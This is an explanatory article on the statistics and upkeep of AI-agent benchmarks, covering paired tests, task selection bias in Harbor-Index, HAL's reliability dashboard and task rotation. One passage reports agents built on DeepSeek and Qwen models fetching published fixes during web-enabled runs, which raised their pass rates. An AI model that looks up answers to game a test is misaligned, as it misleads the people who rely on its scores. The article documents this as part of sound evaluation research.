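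A 5-to-1 split is still not enough to conclude that one agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the six disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 0.22. If there were only five disagreements and all favored the same agent, the probability would be 0.06, just above the usual 5% threshold. For six out of six, it would be 0.03.

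With ten times as many tasks and the same proportions, agent A would win 50 disagreements to 10. The difference would still be 8.9 points, but chance alone would produce such a split less than one time in a million.

Liu and Han calculated how large a difference their own task sets could detect, assuming that two runs disagree on 14% of the tasks, the average in their harness comparisons. With 45 tasks, a true difference of about 13 points shows up only half the time, and no difference is large enough to show up four times in five. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points shows up four times in five. Many published gains from a new harness are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5.

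A tester with a fixed budget also has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each. With N tasks and k runs per agent, the uncertainty in the measured difference is roughly

variance = (D + W/k) / N

where D is how much one agent's true advantage varies from task to task and W is the variation due to luck. Extra runs reduce only the part due to luck, while extra tasks reduce both. New tasks are therefore usually the better purchase for comparing models, which tend to have different strengths. For two harnesses with the same model, D may be close to zero, since Liu and Han found that changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as a rerun did. Repeating old tasks would then work almost as well.

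### Keeping a benchmark working

A benchmark needs maintenance even if its authors never change it. HAL's maintainers, for example, had to deal with changed interfaces and silently replaced models. Shi and colleagues faced a similar problem with two Gemini models that Google offered only as previews. Because the same preview names might later refer to different models, the researchers also recorded the dates of their runs, in April 2026.

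Harnesses change faster still, often daily. Although Liu and Han fixed the versions they used, their main Claude Code runs ranged from release 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. Frequent releases do not always change scores much. With a Claude Code release from a year earlier, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks, though Liu and Han calculate that a test of that size could easily miss a difference of several points.

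Tasks also break when the software they depend on changes or disappears. Shi and colleagues found published solutions that no longer passed their own tests, including four in SWE-bench Verified. They usually attributed the failures to changes in the environment since the benchmark's release, not mistakes in the solutions. They advise benchmark authors to specify the exact version of every software package, distribute the whole scoring system in one container, and check the reference solutions before each release. These steps keep the test stable, but the software that agents work with becomes more outdated each year.

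Published answers can distort rankings as well as inflate scores, because some agents look them up far more often than others. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models usually fetched the published fix, but agents using Claude models did so in 4 of 445 attempts. Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

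Blocking network access does not stop an agent from using answers that are already in its model's training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues give the example of BrokenBench, a fictional benchmark. Write-ups of its 2024 vulnerabilities are public by 2026, so a newly trained agent scores higher because its training data includes them. They also suspect, but have not tested, that a model trained on the general format of such tests could score higher even if the actual tasks were not in its training data.

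A benchmark can also become too easy. On 13 of the 54 benchmarks in the Harbor evaluation, the best models exceed 90%. All 16 combinations of model and harness got identical scores on 731 of the 6,627 tasks, some because every agent passed and others because every agent failed. If those tasks cost as much on average as the rest, about $33,000 of the budget went to tasks that could not affect the ranking. People may keep using a benchmark after it is outdated. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers relied on some datasets for detecting computer intrusions for over a decade, although the datasets were obsolete within two years.

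### Why HAL stopped adding models

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues planned to keep adding benchmarks and current models to HAL for two years, but they have since paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability. As a result, the leaderboard no longer shows how current models compare. The newest model among its top results is Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. They do not mention money or maintenance in their notice on the leaderboard, so the pause is not clear evidence that either became unmanageable.

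Their new reliability dashboard rates agents on consistency, predictability, robustness, safety and self-awareness. Measuring consistency requires repeated attempts at the same task, so it costs more per agent than a single accuracy score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per run in one harness. It solved 52.9% in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. The lower figure should worry a company that leaves the agent unsupervised, because it can't reject bad attempts and try again as a programmer can.

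### A smaller set of harder tasks

Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index to make repeated testing affordable. They started with the 6,627 tasks from their large evaluation and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of 18 attempts. The models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made three attempts per task in their developer's own harness and three in Terminus-2. A cheaper model then checked whether each task's instructions matched its verifier and whether the difficulty came from the work itself, which reduced the number to 307.

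Fourteen people reviewed those tasks, and a panel of three chose 100. More reviewers then examined how agents had failed on each one, fixed what they could and dropped tasks that were still broken or had become too easy. The final set has 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken, so selecting tasks by low scores alone would have included many faulty ones.

One run of all 82 tasks costs between $4 and $293, depending on the agent. Testing nine models, each in two harnesses, cost about $2,100 in total, less than 1% of what the original evaluation cost.

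The set is too small to separate the best agents reliably. GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 23 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code solved 17. By the paired test, this lead would be statistically significant only if GPT-5.5 had solved every task that Claude did. If Claude had solved even one that GPT-5.5 failed, the tasks solved by only one of them would split 7 to 1 at best, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time.

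#### Do today's failures make a neutral test?

Choosing tasks that certain agents fail puts those agents at a disadvantage. Suppose agents A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks, including 40 that both solve. If a new benchmark includes only the 40 tasks that A fails, A scores 0% on it and B scores 50%, although they did equally well on the original.

Harbor-Index uses a milder filter with models from three companies, but the same bias can affect any agent that shares their weaknesses. An agent with different weaknesses benefits because the filter removed many tasks that the agent would fail but the three models could do. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model that Shi and colleagues both used in the filter and tested on the finished set. It had the highest estimated ability in the 54-benchmark evaluation but came third on Harbor-Index, behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Those two models are newer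 and may simply be better, so we can't tell from this result how much the filter mattered.

Which tasks pass the filter also depends on the harnesses used. Terminus-2 made half of the 18 attempts, and it has no built-in image or web tools. A task it always failed for lack of those tools would count as hard and pass the filter, even if the other harnesses solved it in six of their nine attempts. The reviewers who checked why each task was difficult may have caught some of these cases.

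A slower future agent that checks its work more carefully could also run out of time on a task it would otherwise solve. The usual time limit is 1.2 times the running time of the fastest leading model, or up to three hours if every model failed. Of the 1,476 attempts on Harbor-Index, 453 ended at the time limit without an answer.

Some pass marks also come from existing results. When the task is to make software faster, an agent generally has to beat the best result Shi and colleagues had observed. Such tasks leave room for improvement, but they are of little use for telling today's agents apart, and their pass mark depends on the luckiest earlier run.

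Benchmark designers could reduce these biases by filtering tasks with a more varied set of agents and adding some tasks chosen without regard to difficulty. If the agents' ranking on the added tasks differed clearly from their ranking on the filtered ones, the filter would be a likely cause.

### Ranking agents with only a few tasks

Shi and colleagues also found that three tasks per benchmark can nearly reproduce the full ranking of their 16 combinations. Across 52 benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.923, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.99 for WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, but 0.75 for the more varied CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities.

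This overstates what three tasks can do in practice. The researchers picked the tasks that best matched the full results, which a tester would have only after running the whole benchmark. The 16 combinations also ranged from a very small model to frontier ones, so their order was relatively easy to recover. Even with these advantages, a correlation of 0.923 means a combination is typically almost two places from its correct rank. Shi and colleagues cite research in which predictions from a few tasks were much less accurate for models stronger than those used to choose the tasks.

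Whole benchmarks overlap too. Shi and colleagues picked benchmarks one at a time, each time adding the one whose ranking was least like those already chosen. Once they had picked 12 of the 54, every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of those 12. A general factor explained 67% of the variation in scores across benchmarks. A second factor explained 10%, and it completely separated the eight combinations that used Terminus-2 from the eight that used developers' own harnesses.

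The second factor matters for an open benchmark because a tester who chose a small set using results from only one harness could not know whether the set preserves differences between harnesses. An agent built in a new way could also do well on one benchmark and badly on another that had seemed redundant.

### Replacing old tasks

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. Benchmark authors could hold a new round every few months, as organizers of some software-testing competitions do, or regularly generate tasks from newly reported vulnerabilities. New tasks have no published answers at first and can cover current software.

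The main drawback of replacing tasks is that scores from different rounds become hard to compare. If this year's agents score 50% and last year's scored 60%, the new agents may be worse or the new tasks may be harder. Testing a few old agents on the new tasks would help show which, provided their models are still available. But using those results to adjust other agents' scores would be reliable only if the change in tasks affected other designs in the same way. A new round with more web pages and fewer command-line tasks could be harder for a coding agent and easier for a browser agent.

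Agents could also write the new tasks, which would be much cheaper than hiring experts. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that this can become circular. If the agent that writes the tasks has the same weaknesses as the agents taking the test, the benchmark will miss those weaknesses. They recommend using several models with different training data and tools, although this only reduces the problem.
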